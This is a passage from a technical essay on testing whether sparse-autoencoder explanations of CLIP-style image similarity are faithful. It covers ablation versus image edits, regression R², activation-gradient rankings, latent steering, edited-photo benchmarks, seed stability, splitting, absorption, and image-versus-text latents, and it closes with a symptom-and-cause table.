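The usual alternative to removing a latent is to blur or cover part of the photo. A black square may lower the similarity simply because the model has rarely seen photos with black squares. Roberts and colleagues therefore measured how unusual the embeddings become after each kind of edit. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the edited embeddings would have to move to match the original distribution. The other, an out-of-distribution score, compares each edited embedding's distance from its nearest original neighbours with the normal spacing between neighbours.

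Removing a latent gave lower Wasserstein distances and out-of-distribution scores than editing the image. For SigLIP, the Wasserstein distance was 0.14 after removal, 0.20 after heavy blurring and 0.18 after covering the picture in black. The out-of-distribution scores were 1.08, 1.56 and 1.43, respectively. Across the six models, these scores ranged from 0.65 to 1.08 for removal and from 1.06 to 1.39 for each model's best image edit. On VITON-HD clothing photos, removal did better on average from about 200 latents upwards.

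But a smaller edit also gives a lower value, and making no edit would give the best value. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to represent more specific things, so removing one changes less. Roberts and colleagues knew that their image edits were extreme, since the edits made the pictures unrecognisable, and they repeated the comparison with milder versions. The comparison would be fairer still if every edit lowered the similarity by the same amount. The experiment supports removing latents as a way to avoid strange inputs, but it doesn't show that the latents are the right units.

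### Predicting the score from the explanation

The most impressive results come from testing whether the explanation contains enough information to reconstruct the similarity score. Roberts and colleagues drew 3,000 random pairs of images and computed an explanation vector for each pair, with one importance value per latent. They fitted a linear regression on 80% of the pairs to predict the similarity from the vector, then tested it on the rest. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for anything worse.

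In the paper's main comparison for cosine similarity, R² is 0.94 for its ablation method, 0.88 for products of activations, 0.74 for image gradients and 0.73 for blurring. The ablation and blur figures are for 1,500 latents, but the figure for activation products matches the appendix result for 500 latents. This table shows the appendix results by dictionary size.

| Explanation vector | 100 latents | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
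|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of each latent | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | −14.8 |
| Product of activations | 0.86 | 0.88 | −866 | −6,779 | −419,202 |
| Blurring each concept | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

At 500 latents, where all three methods work, ablation leads products by 0.08 and blurring by 0.13. The headline comparison therefore slightly understates ablation's lead over products and overstates its lead over blurring.

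A high R² doesn't show that the latents are meaningful. For a dot product with exact reconstruction, the completeness theorem guarantees that the importances add up to twice the score, so a regression that gives every latent a coefficient of ½ would predict every score exactly. The raw coordinates of a CLIP embedding would also give a perfect R², because their products add up to the dot product, and so would random directions that reconstruct the embedding exactly. Roberts and colleagues used cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, to which the theorem doesn't apply. But for cosine, the importances of many small, perpendicular latents still add up to roughly twice the score, so the regression would recover much of the score even if the latents were meaningless.

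The regression can also fail to detect errors in the size of a feature's share. If a method overstated the importance of stripes tenfold in every pair, the regression would give stripes a coefficient one tenth as large and predict the score just as well, but the explanation would still show the inflated number. Adding up the shares without fitting coefficients, and comparing the sum with the score, is a stricter test.

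Random pairs are also an easier test than search results, which are nearly always close neighbours. The ablation method's typical prediction error was 0.02, which can be as large as the gap between two adjacent results.

The collapse at 2,000 latents probably comes from the regression. With 2,400 training pairs, it has to estimate 2,000 coefficients, and it can fit accidents of the training pairs instead of a general rule. For well-behaved inputs, the expected error on new pairs grows by a factor of

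1 + p / (n − p − 1)

for p coefficients and n training pairs. This factor is 2.7 for 1,500 latents and 6.0 for 2,000. Going from one to the other would lower R² from 0.94 to about 0.86, so ordinary overfitting can't account for −14.8 on its own.

I suspect that rare latents cause the rest of the failure. If a latent is almost always inactive in the training pairs, they barely constrain its coefficient, which can become very large. A single test pair that strongly activates the latent then produces a wildly wrong prediction. This fits the order in which the methods fail. A product of activations has fewer usable examples than ablation because it is zero unless both images activate the latent, while ablation needs only one active image. The published figures are also averages over models and runs, so a few bad runs could dominate them.

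Rerunning the regression with a much larger sample of pairs, or with a penalty on large coefficients, would be an easy test. If R² returned to 0.9 or more, the regression caused the R² of −14.8. Until someone tries this, that score is no reason to avoid dictionaries with 2,000 latents.

### Strong activations that don't matter

A latent can be strongly active and still have little effect on the similarity score, so a list of the strongest latents may not explain the score faithfully. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From What to How* for the similarity between an image and a class name. They trained TopK SAEs with 30,000 latents on the class token after the last transformer layer of several CLIP models. For 50 photos from each of 100 ImageNet classes, they ranked the latents in several ways and set the top ten to zero, one after another. If a ranking is faithful, the score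 should fall quickly. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every latent at zero and restoring the top-ranked ones first.

Rankings that accounted for the output generally did best in both directions. Ranking by activation alone did poorly, though usually better than a random order. In the two largest models, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, this ranking went wrong at the first step. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that some highly active latents contribute nothing to the output and may even counteract it.

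Their preferred measure multiplies a latent's activation by the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score changes with that activation. For an SAE on the final embedding, with decoder directions of length 1, the relevance of latent i to the cosine c between x and y is

(aᵢ / ‖x‖) × [cos(dᵢ, y) − c · cos(dᵢ, x)]

The activation is only one factor. The bracket compares how well the latent's direction fits the other image with how well it fits its own image. If the fit with the other image is too weak, a large activation makes the images less similar.

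Suppose x and y have length 1 and a cosine of 0.60, and a latent accounts for a quarter of the squared length of x (an activation of 0.5 along a direction perpendicular to the rest). Its direction has a cosine of 0.16 with y. Removing the latent lowers the dot product from 0.60 to 0.52, but it also shortens x from 1 to 0.87, so the cosine stays at 0.60. The match doesn't depend on this latent, even though it may well be the strongest in the image.

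The gradient formula gives −0.07 for this latent instead of zero because it is accurate only for small changes. Dreyer and colleagues use it to avoid a separate calculation for every latent, since their SAE comes before CLIP's final normalisation and projection. On the final embedding, calculating the exact effect of removing each latent takes so little compute that the approximation is unnecessary. Scaling x up or down leaves the cosine unchanged, so the gradient values for all parts of x, including the mean and the residual, add up to zero and can't be read as shares of the similarity.

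Latents that activate strongly are also easier to interpret. In ViT-L/14, the strength of a latent's top activations correlated at 0.75 with how alike its top images looked. A list ranked by activation therefore tends to look convincing whether or not its latents affect the similarity score.

Dreyer and colleagues also averaged each latent's relevance over a set of reference images and used the same ranking for a whole class. This worked much worse with random images than with images from the class, so someone explaining a cluster of police cars should average over police cars, not over the whole collection. The experiments used image–text scores. The formula is the same when y is an image, but the rankings may perform differently.

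### Raising the "germany" latent

Zaigrajew and colleagues intervened in the opposite direction when they raised the "germany" latent of their Irish police car from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30. They decoded each result back into a CLIP embedding and searched again. The original photo stayed in first place, though further away each time. A German police car took second place. (The text describes the photo it replaced as Irish, while the caption describes it as British.)

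The edit shows that the latent's decoder direction points from police cars in general towards German ones, and that the rest of the embedding still represents a police car. Such an edit would be useful in a search tool that lets people ask for "the same, but German".

Raising the "germany" latent to 20 gives poor evidence about the original match. That activation is far outside the normal range, where even values above 15 are rare. For an embedding of average length, if the "germany" direction is perpendicular to the rest of the embedding, raising the latent to 20 leaves a cosine of about 0.82 between the original and edited embeddings, and raising it to 30 leaves 0.69. There may be no photo with an embedding like that. By contrast, if two Irish police cars both have an activation of 0.3, the product of their activations adds only about 0.0001 to their cosine.

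Raising almost any latent far enough will change an image's neighbours, because the further the embedding moves along the latent's direction, the more the search favours the images that lie furthest along it. The same applies to a gender classifier that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photos. Raising "bearded" pushed its output towards male and raising "blonde" pushed it towards female, until the probability levelled off. The classifier has a single layer, so raising any latent far enough will shift its output unless the latent's direction is perpendicular to the classifier's weights. The direction of the shift is informative, but the levelling-off mostly reflects how the classifier turns a score into a probability.

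A more informative version of the "germany" edit would keep the latent within the range that real photos produce. One test would raise it to the level found in German police cars, and another would lower it from 0.3 to zero to see whether the original neighbours change. A control would raise other latents by the same amount. If raising "ireland" also brought up a German car, the result would have little to do with Germany.

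### Editing the picture

Dreyer and colleagues tested an SAE explanation by editing images instead of embeddings. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanomas from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin photos. Two of the SAE latents that most influenced the classifier responded to a red or pink hue in the background. To check the hue's effect independently of the SAE, they made the photos redder, and the results confirmed it. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions, as one would expect if the classifier treated redness as a sign of a harmless lesion.

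*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this systematically with two sets of edited photos. In synCUB, an image generator changes one attribute of a bird, for example by turning a plain breast into a spotted one, but keeps the same bird, pose and background. In synCOCO, the generator removes one kind of object from an everyday scene. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

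Before using the edits, they match latents to human annotations on the original photos. For each attribute, they look for up to three latents that together are active in the photos with the attribute and inactive in the others. The F1 score of that match, averaged over all attributes, is the MATCHScore. The edited pairs then show whether the matched latents respond:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the latents for the attribute that an edit adds, counting off as 0 and on as 1, and Δ_rem is the same average for the attribute that it removes. Suppose an edit changes birds' plain breasts to spotted ones in 100 photos. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 photos and the "plain" latents switch off in 30, with no changes the other way, the score is Δ_add − Δ_rem = 0.40 − (−0.30) = 0.70. Latents for attributes that the edits did not change stayed stable.

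Edited photos could also test the explanation of a particular match, which the study doesn't attempt. Suppose the query x has a cosine of 0.62 with photo y, and painting over the chequered pattern in y lowers the cosine to 0.56. The earlier formula for the difference between two results divides this drop of 0.06 among the latents. If "chequered pattern" accounts for 0.04 of it, the result supports the explanation. If the latent's activation hardly changes, the latent responds to something other than the pattern. If the latent switches off but the cosine stays at 0.62, something else in the edited photo has made up for it, so the match doesn't depend on the pattern in the way the list suggests.

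### Trained and untrained SAEs

The concept-annotation study also tested the measures by computing each one for trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE with random weights, and random activations. A measure of interpretability should be much lower for the last two.

| Measure | Untrained SAE or random activations |
|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower than for trained SAEs |
| TAPAScore | Close to zero for both |
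| Monosemanticity score (MS) | Little change |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS), which uses a predictor trained on attributes | Little change on birds, lower on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Higher for the untrained SAE, lower for random activations |

Random projections preserve distances fairly well, so an SAE with random weights can keep neighbours together even though none of its latents is meaningful. This helps explain the result for CKNNA, the neighbour measure that Zaigrajew and colleagues report. CKNNA is still useful for checking whether shared activations reflect closeness in CLIP's space, but it isn't evidence that the latents are interpretable. The MS result supports a narrower conclusion, because the study averaged MS over all latents, while Pach and colleagues designed it to judge one latent at a time.

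The study's other main finding is that larger dictionaries can make latents less responsive to the right edits. It compared four types of SAE trained on CLIP embeddings, with 128 to 4,096 latents. On the bird photos, the MATCHScore of TopK SAEs, minus that of an untrained SAE, kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents per batch instead of per image, did best on matching with 512 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs did best with 256. TAPAScore followed a similar pattern for both types.

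On everyday scenes, matching levelled off around 512 to 1,024 latents for all SAE types, and TAPAScore then declined for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, it declined only at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 latents, though their scores were lower overall. The study recommends moderate SAE sizes.

This is a reason to be wary of a very large dictionary, but I wouldn't take 512 or 1,024 as a target for general photo search. The SAEs were trained and tested on the same narrow collections, and the score only covers annotated concepts, with at most three latents per attribute. If a large dictionary spreads "spotted" over ten latents, the TAPAScore may drop, although we can still add up the contributions of all ten to explain a similarity score. The police-car SAE also has 6,144 latents, which is beyond the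 range tested.

A good MATCHScore can't replace the edits either. Across the SAEs trained on everyday scenes, MATCHScore had almost no correlation with TAPAScore when the match could use three latents, and a negative correlation when the match could use only one latent.

### A minimum set of tests

Four tests cover the main ways an explanation can look faithful when it isn't. They should use several hundred query–result pairs drawn at random from real searches, because hand-picked examples tend to be the ones where the explanation works.

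1. **The residual.** Calculate how much of each result's score, and of its lead over the next results, comes from the residual. Report the worst 5% of pairs as well as the median. If a photo leads by 0.15 and the residual supplies 0.08 of that, no list of latents can explain most of the lead.

2. **Random latents of equal size.** Remove the listed latents from the result and record how many places it drops. Repeat this many times with the same number of randomly chosen active latents, keeping only the sets whose combined vector has about the same length. The listed latents should cause a larger drop than at least 95% of the random sets. Random directions are too easy a comparison, since they usually have little connection to either image.

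3. **Random and near-miss pairs.** Explain the query's similarity to random photos and to photos that just missed the results. If the same latents come top with similar amounts, they describe the query or the whole collection, and not this match. Edited photos that differ in one property are the best near misses. With unedited photos, average over a few dozen.

4. **An untrained SAE.** Give an SAE of the same size random encoder weights, and fit only its decoder to the embeddings so that it rebuilds them as well as it can. Then run the whole procedure again, including the naming. Any test that this SAE passes equally well is no evidence that training found meaningful latents. (Retraining from a new random seed checks something different, namely whether the dictionary is stable.)

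A list ranked by contribution passes the comparison with random latents more easily than one ranked by activation, rarity or ease of naming, because ranking by contribution uses almost the same dot products as the test. The tests with the edited photos and the untrained SAE are the ones that could prove a contribution-ranked list wrong.

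## Failures that come from the learned dictionary

An explanation can divide a similarity score correctly and still depend on a latent that would disappear if the SAE were retrained. A dictionary can also spread one concept over several latents, use different latents for photos and captions of the same thing, or lack latents for the concepts in a new collection. The contributions add up to the score in all these cases, so checking the total doesn't reveal the fault.

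### Rare latents change between training runs

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on MSCOCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, another vision-language model. For SigLIP 2 they trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents each, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired every latent in one with a latent in the other so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible:

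stability = (1/c) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′ᵢ

Here c is the number of latents and d′ᵢ is the direction of latent i's partner. Identical dictionaries would score 1, but the five runs averaged 0.16. Stability rose to 0.92 when the comparison covered only the 512 latents with the highest average activation in each run, which account for about 99% of all activation. If these 512 keep their partners in the full comparison, the other 3,584 latents average about 0.05, which is no better than random directions.

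Rare latents vary this much because they barely affect the training loss. Suppose a latent for yaks accounts for 0.2 of the squared length of the embedding for one image in 10,000. It lowers the average reconstruction error by 0.00002. A latent for red that accounts for 0.05 in one image in ten lowers the error by 0.005, or 250 times as much. Training therefore finds about the same direction for red in every run, while the yak direction depends largely on the random starting point. A rare latent can still have a clear meaning, like the ones Papadimitriou and colleagues found for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but it may be missing from the next run.

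This is a problem for explanations because the rules that make a list informative also favour rare latents. In the earlier example with three latents, "police car" had an average activation of 0.0075, compared with 4.5 for "outdoor photo". "Police car" better explains why two photos match, but it is less likely to reappear if the autoencoder is retrained. In a second run, its contribution might move to "emergency vehicle" and "chequered pattern", and a reader would get a different reason for the same score.

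The 0.16 figure probably overstates the problem, since it includes thousands of latents that hardly ever activate and that few explanations would list. The agreement at 0.92 is still imperfect, because two directions with that cosine are 23 degrees apart, and 15% of the squared length of one is perpendicular to the other.

The learned dictionary also depends on the mix of images and texts in the training data. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to texts from 5:1 to 1:5 and found that a larger share of images led to more image latents. The most active latents stayed in similar places on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, but a map is weaker evidence of stability than a stability score. All of the images came from MSCOCO, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a different photo collection.

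A practical remedy is to train five SAEs, which takes little compute on final embeddings, and explain the pair with each. A latent is fairly safe to rely on if at least four of the runs contain a matching latent, with a cosine above 0.9 and a similar contribution to the score. A latent that fails this check needs a warning but should not be deleted, because the yak photos may really share a yak latent that the other runs missed.

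Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that when a concept varies continuously, several sets of directions can describe it equally well. In that case, it is better to compare the combined contribution of the related latents across runs than to match latents one to one.

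### Archetypal SAEs

Nothing in ordinary SAE training keeps a decoder direction close to real embeddings. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, mention the concern that directions far from the data contribute to instability. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for large vision models, address it by building each direction from data points:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + wᵢₙcₙ

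The c's are representative embeddings, such as the centres of clusters. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1, so each direction is a weighted average of embeddings. A relaxed version also allows a small deviation from that average. Restricting the directions in this way leaves far fewer possible ones, which should make two runs more alike.

The restriction makes rare concepts harder to represent. If the collection contains only a few yak photos, there may be no representative point for yaks, and the nearest available average could describe cattle in general. Such a latent would be more stable but less specific. An average of yak photos also includes whatever surrounds the animals, such as grass and mountains. If the embeddings aren't centred, every average also contains the common mean, which makes all the directions more similar. An average is usually shorter than the embeddings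 it averages, so the directions also need rescaling to length 1.

Stability is also a limited goal, since five training runs can all produce the same latent that mixes yaks with mountains. Archetypal SAEs are worth trying when explanations have to stay the same after retraining, for example in a catalogue that a company updates every month. Their latents' names and contributions still need the same tests as any other SAE's.

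### Splitting and absorption

In splitting, several latents divide up a concept that a person would treat as one. In absorption, a general latent such as "dog" doesn't activate when a more specific one, such as "poodle", does. Either can leave two photos of dogs with no dog latent in common.

Suppose photo A shows a poodle on grass and photo B shows a retriever on grass. The dictionary has a latent for each breed, with a cosine of 0.8 between their directions, and a perpendicular latent for grass. Each photo activates its breed latent at 3 and the grass latent at 1. With no mean or residual, the cosine is

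(3 × 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 8.2/10 = 0.82

The two photos have only one active latent in common, grass, which contributes 0.10 to the score. The remaining 0.72 comes from the cross term between the "poodle" and "retriever" latents. Listing only the shared latents would attribute the match to grass and miss 88% of the score.

Three perpendicular latents can replace the two breed latents without changing the embeddings. One represents what dogs have in common, one what is specific to poodles, and one what is specific to retrievers. Each photo then activates the general dog latent at 2.68 (3 × √0.8) and its own breed latent at 1.34 (3 × √0.2).

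| | Breed latents only | With a general dog latent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: dog | none | 0.72 |
| Shared: grass | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cross terms | 0.72 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Active latents per photo | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of activations per photo | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The second dictionary gives the better explanation, but training for sparsity favours the first. The first dictionary's activations add up to 4.0 instead of 5.0, so its L1 penalty is lower, and in a TopK SAE it uses one fewer of the k active latents. A sparsity constraint meant to make latents readable can therefore remove the latent that a reader would want in the explanation.

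Absorption has the same cause. A dictionary's "dog" latent may activate only for mongrels and unusual breeds, while its poodle latent also represents the general concept of a dog. Chanin and colleagues described this in language models in 2024, where a latent for words that begin with a certain letter failed to activate on some words that had their own latents. We can't infer from that result how common absorption is in CLIP. Splitting does occur in CLIP, where *Discover-then-Name* found separate latents for arch bridges and suspension bridges.

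The simplest remedy leaves the dictionary alone and adds up related latents. For a group G, the contribution is

Σ aᵢbⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), over all i and j in G

For the two breed latents this gives 0.72, which the explanation can list as "dogs". The fixed-length shares would assign 0.36 to each breed. These add up to the correct total, but a reader would be puzzled to see "poodle" listed for a pair with only one poodle. Grouping latents whose directions have a cosine above, say, 0.7 catches the large cross terms. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and a chain of similar latents can put dogs, wolves and foxes in one group. People should look at the images for each group before naming it.

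Changing the training can also help. Bussmann and colleagues published a Matryoshka SAE in 2025 that trains nested dictionaries, in which a small set of latents has to reconstruct the embedding without the others. This encourages the small set to keep general concepts. The Matryoshka SAE in the police-car example lacks this protection because it nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary.

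A smaller dictionary reduces splitting but can merge concepts that should be separate. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Same Concept, Different Directions* for a simplified SAE that activates one latent at a time. When it has fewer latents than concept directions, some directions must share a latent. If the concepts have equal strength, the directions that share a latent tend to be close in angle. Two breeds with a cosine of 0.8 would be early candidates for merging, as would a police car and an ambulance if their directions are close.

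Merging can also produce a scattered heat map. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reports a latent for a park bench that also activated on the grass around it. The paper's SAEs work on the patches of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Its method groups patches that are close together and attend to each other, then adds penalties that encourage a latent to cover a whole group and different groups to use different latents. At layer 15, this raised the overlap between latents and visual regions from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is perfect. The method doesn't apply to an SAE on the final embedding, which has no patches to group.

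### Separate latents for images and text

Many teams train one SAE on images and captions together, hoping that a photo of a giraffe and the word "giraffe" will activate the same latent. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how often this happens by computing, for each latent,

modality score = average activation on images / (average on images + average on texts)

A score of 1 means that only images activate the latent, and 0 means that only texts do. In all four models, most latents scored near 0 or 1, and nearly all of the activation came from these latents.

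Many of these latents had directions almost perpendicular to the difference between image and text embeddings. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off that sparsity imposes. Suppose giraffe captions have a dot product of 0.30 with the giraffe direction and giraffe photos have 0.24, because the direction is slightly closer to text. If the cut-off is 0.27, only the captions activate the latent. It then looks specific to text, although its direction matches the photos almost as well.

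This split can mislead a user who searches for a latent by typing its name. The phrase "police car" may activate a text latent that is inactive for both photos, which would wrongly suggest that police cars have nothing to do with the match. An SAE trained only on images avoids the split in its dictionary, but its latents still need names, and naming them brings back the difference between images and texts.

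Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that much of the split comes from how people train the SAE. They start from the idea that a truly shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and in texts, which they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. Their aligned SAE adds a small reward for similar activations on a photo and its caption:

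loss = ordinary SAE loss − β × average cosine between the activations of matching pairs

with β around 0.0001. They trained it on a million embeddings from each of six models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. In the aligned SAEs, most latents respond to both images and texts, and a few very active ones respond to one kind of input and account for the modality gap. Reconstruction hardly suffered. For the smaller CLIP model, the share of variance explained fell from 0.859 to 0.837, and for SigLIP 2 it rose from 0.884 to 0.885.

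The paper also measures how much shared latents contribute to the match between photos and captions, relative to single-modality latents. It describes a more than tenfold increase in this ratio across models, but its table shows this only for the smaller CLIP model, where the ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. The claim that single-modality latents can be removed without harm also does not hold for the smaller CLIP model, where removing them from the aligned SAE still lowered the retrieval score by 0.125, compared with at most 0.021 for the other models.

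Lee and colleagues dispute the remedy. They trained separate SAEs on images and captions and looked for latents that activate on matching pairs. In CLIP, the activations of an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between the latents' directions was only 0.58. For policeman, the cosine was 0.50. If one latent has to represent both directions, its best direction is halfway between them. For two directions with cosine ρ, this loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength, which is 21% for baseball and 25% for policeman.

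Their alternative keeps the two SAEs separate and then pairs latents by how strongly their activations correlate. They compared this with shared SAEs on the smaller CLIP model, using the same total number of parameters. The retrieval column shows how often the activations ranked a correct caption first for an MSCOCO photo.

| Training | Reconstruction error | Correct caption first | ImageNet accuracy |
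|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with a group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Pairing afterwards is clearly better at retrieval, although 16% is still low. The Iso-Energy reward left the reconstruction error almost unchanged in this test, so the harm that Lee and colleagues predict seems to appear only at a larger weight than usual. When they raised the weight on artificial data, the latents did drift away from the true directions. The results are hard to reconcile fully because the two teams used different training data and measures. For explaining image pairs, an SAE trained on images alone is the safer choice, because its training includes no captions that could shift its directions away from the photos.

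This limits what we can infer from a feature name taken from text. If the image and text directions for a concept have a cosine of about 0.5, a good name may score no higher than that, so Zaigrajew and colleagues' threshold of 0.42 leaves little margin for separating good names from wrong ones. A wrong word can also score slightly higher than the right one because its text direction happens to lie closer to the feature. Part of the difference between the image and text directions may come from the modality gap, which is another reason to centre images and words separately.

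Captions can suggest better names for image latents. With a set of captioned photos, one can find the text latent whose activations correlate best with those of the image latent, then read the captions that activate it. One-to-one pairing gives every latent a match, even a weakly correlated one, so the method also needs a minimum correlation.

Some image latents have no counterpart in text, such as those Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues found for badly cropped images. Bad cropping can be a real similarity between two photos, so deleting image-only latents would make the explanation less accurate.

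### Continuous concepts and relations

SAEs work best when each concept has its own direction and the concepts are easy to separate. Hindupur and colleagues show that the best type of SAE depends on how the concepts are arranged. Each ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these SAEs suit concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK SAEs keep only the latents with the highest activations, which suits concepts that differ in angle, but they give every input the same number of active latents.

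The first tests used artificial clusters. When a flat boundary could separate a cluster from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified it with an F1 score of 1. When no flat boundary could, the score was at most 0.5. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. Body pose could cause this problem in photos, since every joint can move separately. A TopK SAE with a small k might capture that two people are dancing but leave the positions of their arms in the residual.

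Hindupur and colleagues also propose an SAE of their own, called SpaDE, which activates latents by distance instead of by dot product:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Each wᵢ is a learned point in the embedding space, and sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative activations that add up to 1, most of them zero. On DINOv2 patches from ten ImageNet classes, this SAE's best latents matched the classes better than those of the other SAEs. However, the tests used concepts that exclude one another, while a street photo contains many concepts at once. The activations must add up to 1, so "police car" could also become weaker in a photo just because other latents are active.

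Colour poses another difficulty because hues form a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found curved structures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where colours lie on a curved surface and days of the week form a loop. An SAE can represent a curve with a few latents that are active along all of it, or with many latents that each cover one stretch. The SAEs they trained on Llama mostly fell between these two, with many overlapping latents. Among the latents for calendar years, some covered a decade and others activated on every tenth year, so 1974 and 1984 could share a latent that isn't active for 1985.

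Suppose hue is a circle of radius 1, with a red latent at 0 degrees and an orange latent at 60 degrees, and only the nearer latent is active. Photos of two cars with hues at −5 and +5 degrees both activate red, and the product of their activations is 0.99. Two cars at 25 and 35 degrees are just as similar in hue (the cosine is 0.985 for both pairs), but one activates red and the other orange. The same-latent part of their similarity is therefore zero, while the cross term supplies 0.41 and the residual supplies the other 0.57. A small difference in hue near the boundary between two latents can thus change whether an explanation mentions colour.

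One can test for this by recolouring a car in small steps and plotting the latents' activations. If one latent fades as the next one rises, the latents belong together and the explanation should add up their contributions. To find such groups without edited photos, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues fit a model of which latents are active together:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, hᵢ accounts for how often it is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j. A strongly negative J can mean that two latents cover neighbouring stretches of one curve. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, J separated the groups clearly, but the cosine between directions didn't. Latents with mixed meanings make the groups harder to separate, and the researchers call the method a workaround. The cosine between directions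 is still the right guide for adding up a similarity score, since two perpendicular latents have no cross term.

Relations between objects are harder to represent as a sum of directions. If "dog", "man" and "chasing" each have one latent, a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog activate the same three latents, so both photos get the same explanation. A separate latent for each arrangement would solve this, but the number of arrangements grows quickly. Some information about the arrangement may also end up in the residual. This reasoning is based on the arithmetic, not on measurements of CLIP. A direct test would take two pictures with the same objects in swapped roles and check whether any latent changes as much as the embedding does.

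Straight directions are still a reasonable first approximation for measuring how much a group of latents contributes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues themselves argue that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the shape of the embeddings, even if it spreads that shape over many latents. A short stretch of a curve is also nearly straight, and search results are usually close neighbours. Straight directions are less reliable for listing what two photos share, because the list can change at a boundary that means nothing to the reader.

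### A dictionary from another image collection

An SAE trained on web photos may fit X-rays or product pictures badly, partly because their average embedding differs from the one used in training. Suppose centred embeddings have length 1 and the average of a collection of X-rays lies 0.5 away from the training average. Two of these images then have a dot product of 0.25 on average, because both are X-rays. The latents that represent this offset will be active in nearly every image and appear near the top of every explanation. The SAE still needs inputs centred on the training average, but comparing each result with near misses from the same collection removes most of the offset.

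The second effect is that the dictionary may lack concepts that appear in the new images. If the training photos contained no fractures, the dictionary probably has no latent for them. A fracture in an X-ray then ends up in the residual or in latents for things that look slightly similar, such as cracks in a wall. A name like "cracked wall" would be wrong for the X-ray even though it is accurate for web photos.

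An SAE trained on one collection can work well on a similar one. The sleeve latents that Roberts and colleagues trained on one set of clothing photos also picked out sleeves in another. For a very different collection, it is safest to train a new SAE on that collection, or on a mixture of old and new images. But the new latents need new names, and a small collection may not contain enough examples for the SAE to learn rare features.

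Training a new SAE can't recover information that the embedding doesn't contain. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photos, paintings, clip art and drawings. A model trained on several styles but no sketches classified sketches with 30.1% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for one that had also seen sketches of the tested classes. With very simple line drawings, generalisation failed even when the training styles were diverse. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of features shared with the other styles. Similarly, if CLIP places two medical scans close together only because both are grey, an SAE can reveal that, but it can't find a diagnosis that the embedding doesn't encode.

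### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The top latent disappears after retraining | Unstable rare latent | Explain the pair with five SAEs from different seeds and compare the contributions |
| The score is high but the photos share few latents | Splitting, or a boundary in a continuous concept | List the largest cross terms and add up latents with similar directions |
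| "Dog" is silent on an obvious dog | Absorption | Look for an active latent with a similar direction, such as a breed |
| One latent responds to two different things | Dictionary too small, so concepts merged | Train a larger SAE and see whether the latent divides |
| Typing a word activates latents that are silent in both photos | Separate image and text latents | Find the latent from labelled photos instead |
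| A name fits the images but its cosine is only about 0.5 | Different image and text directions | Keep the name if it passes on unseen images |
| A small change of colour or pose switches the latents | Continuous concept spread over several latents | Edit the photo in small steps and plot the activations |
| Swapping two objects' roles leaves the explanation unchanged | Relation missing from the latents | Compare the change in the embedding with the change in its reconstruction |
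| The same latents lead every explanation in a new collection | Shifted average, or dense latents | Compare average activations in the old and new collections |
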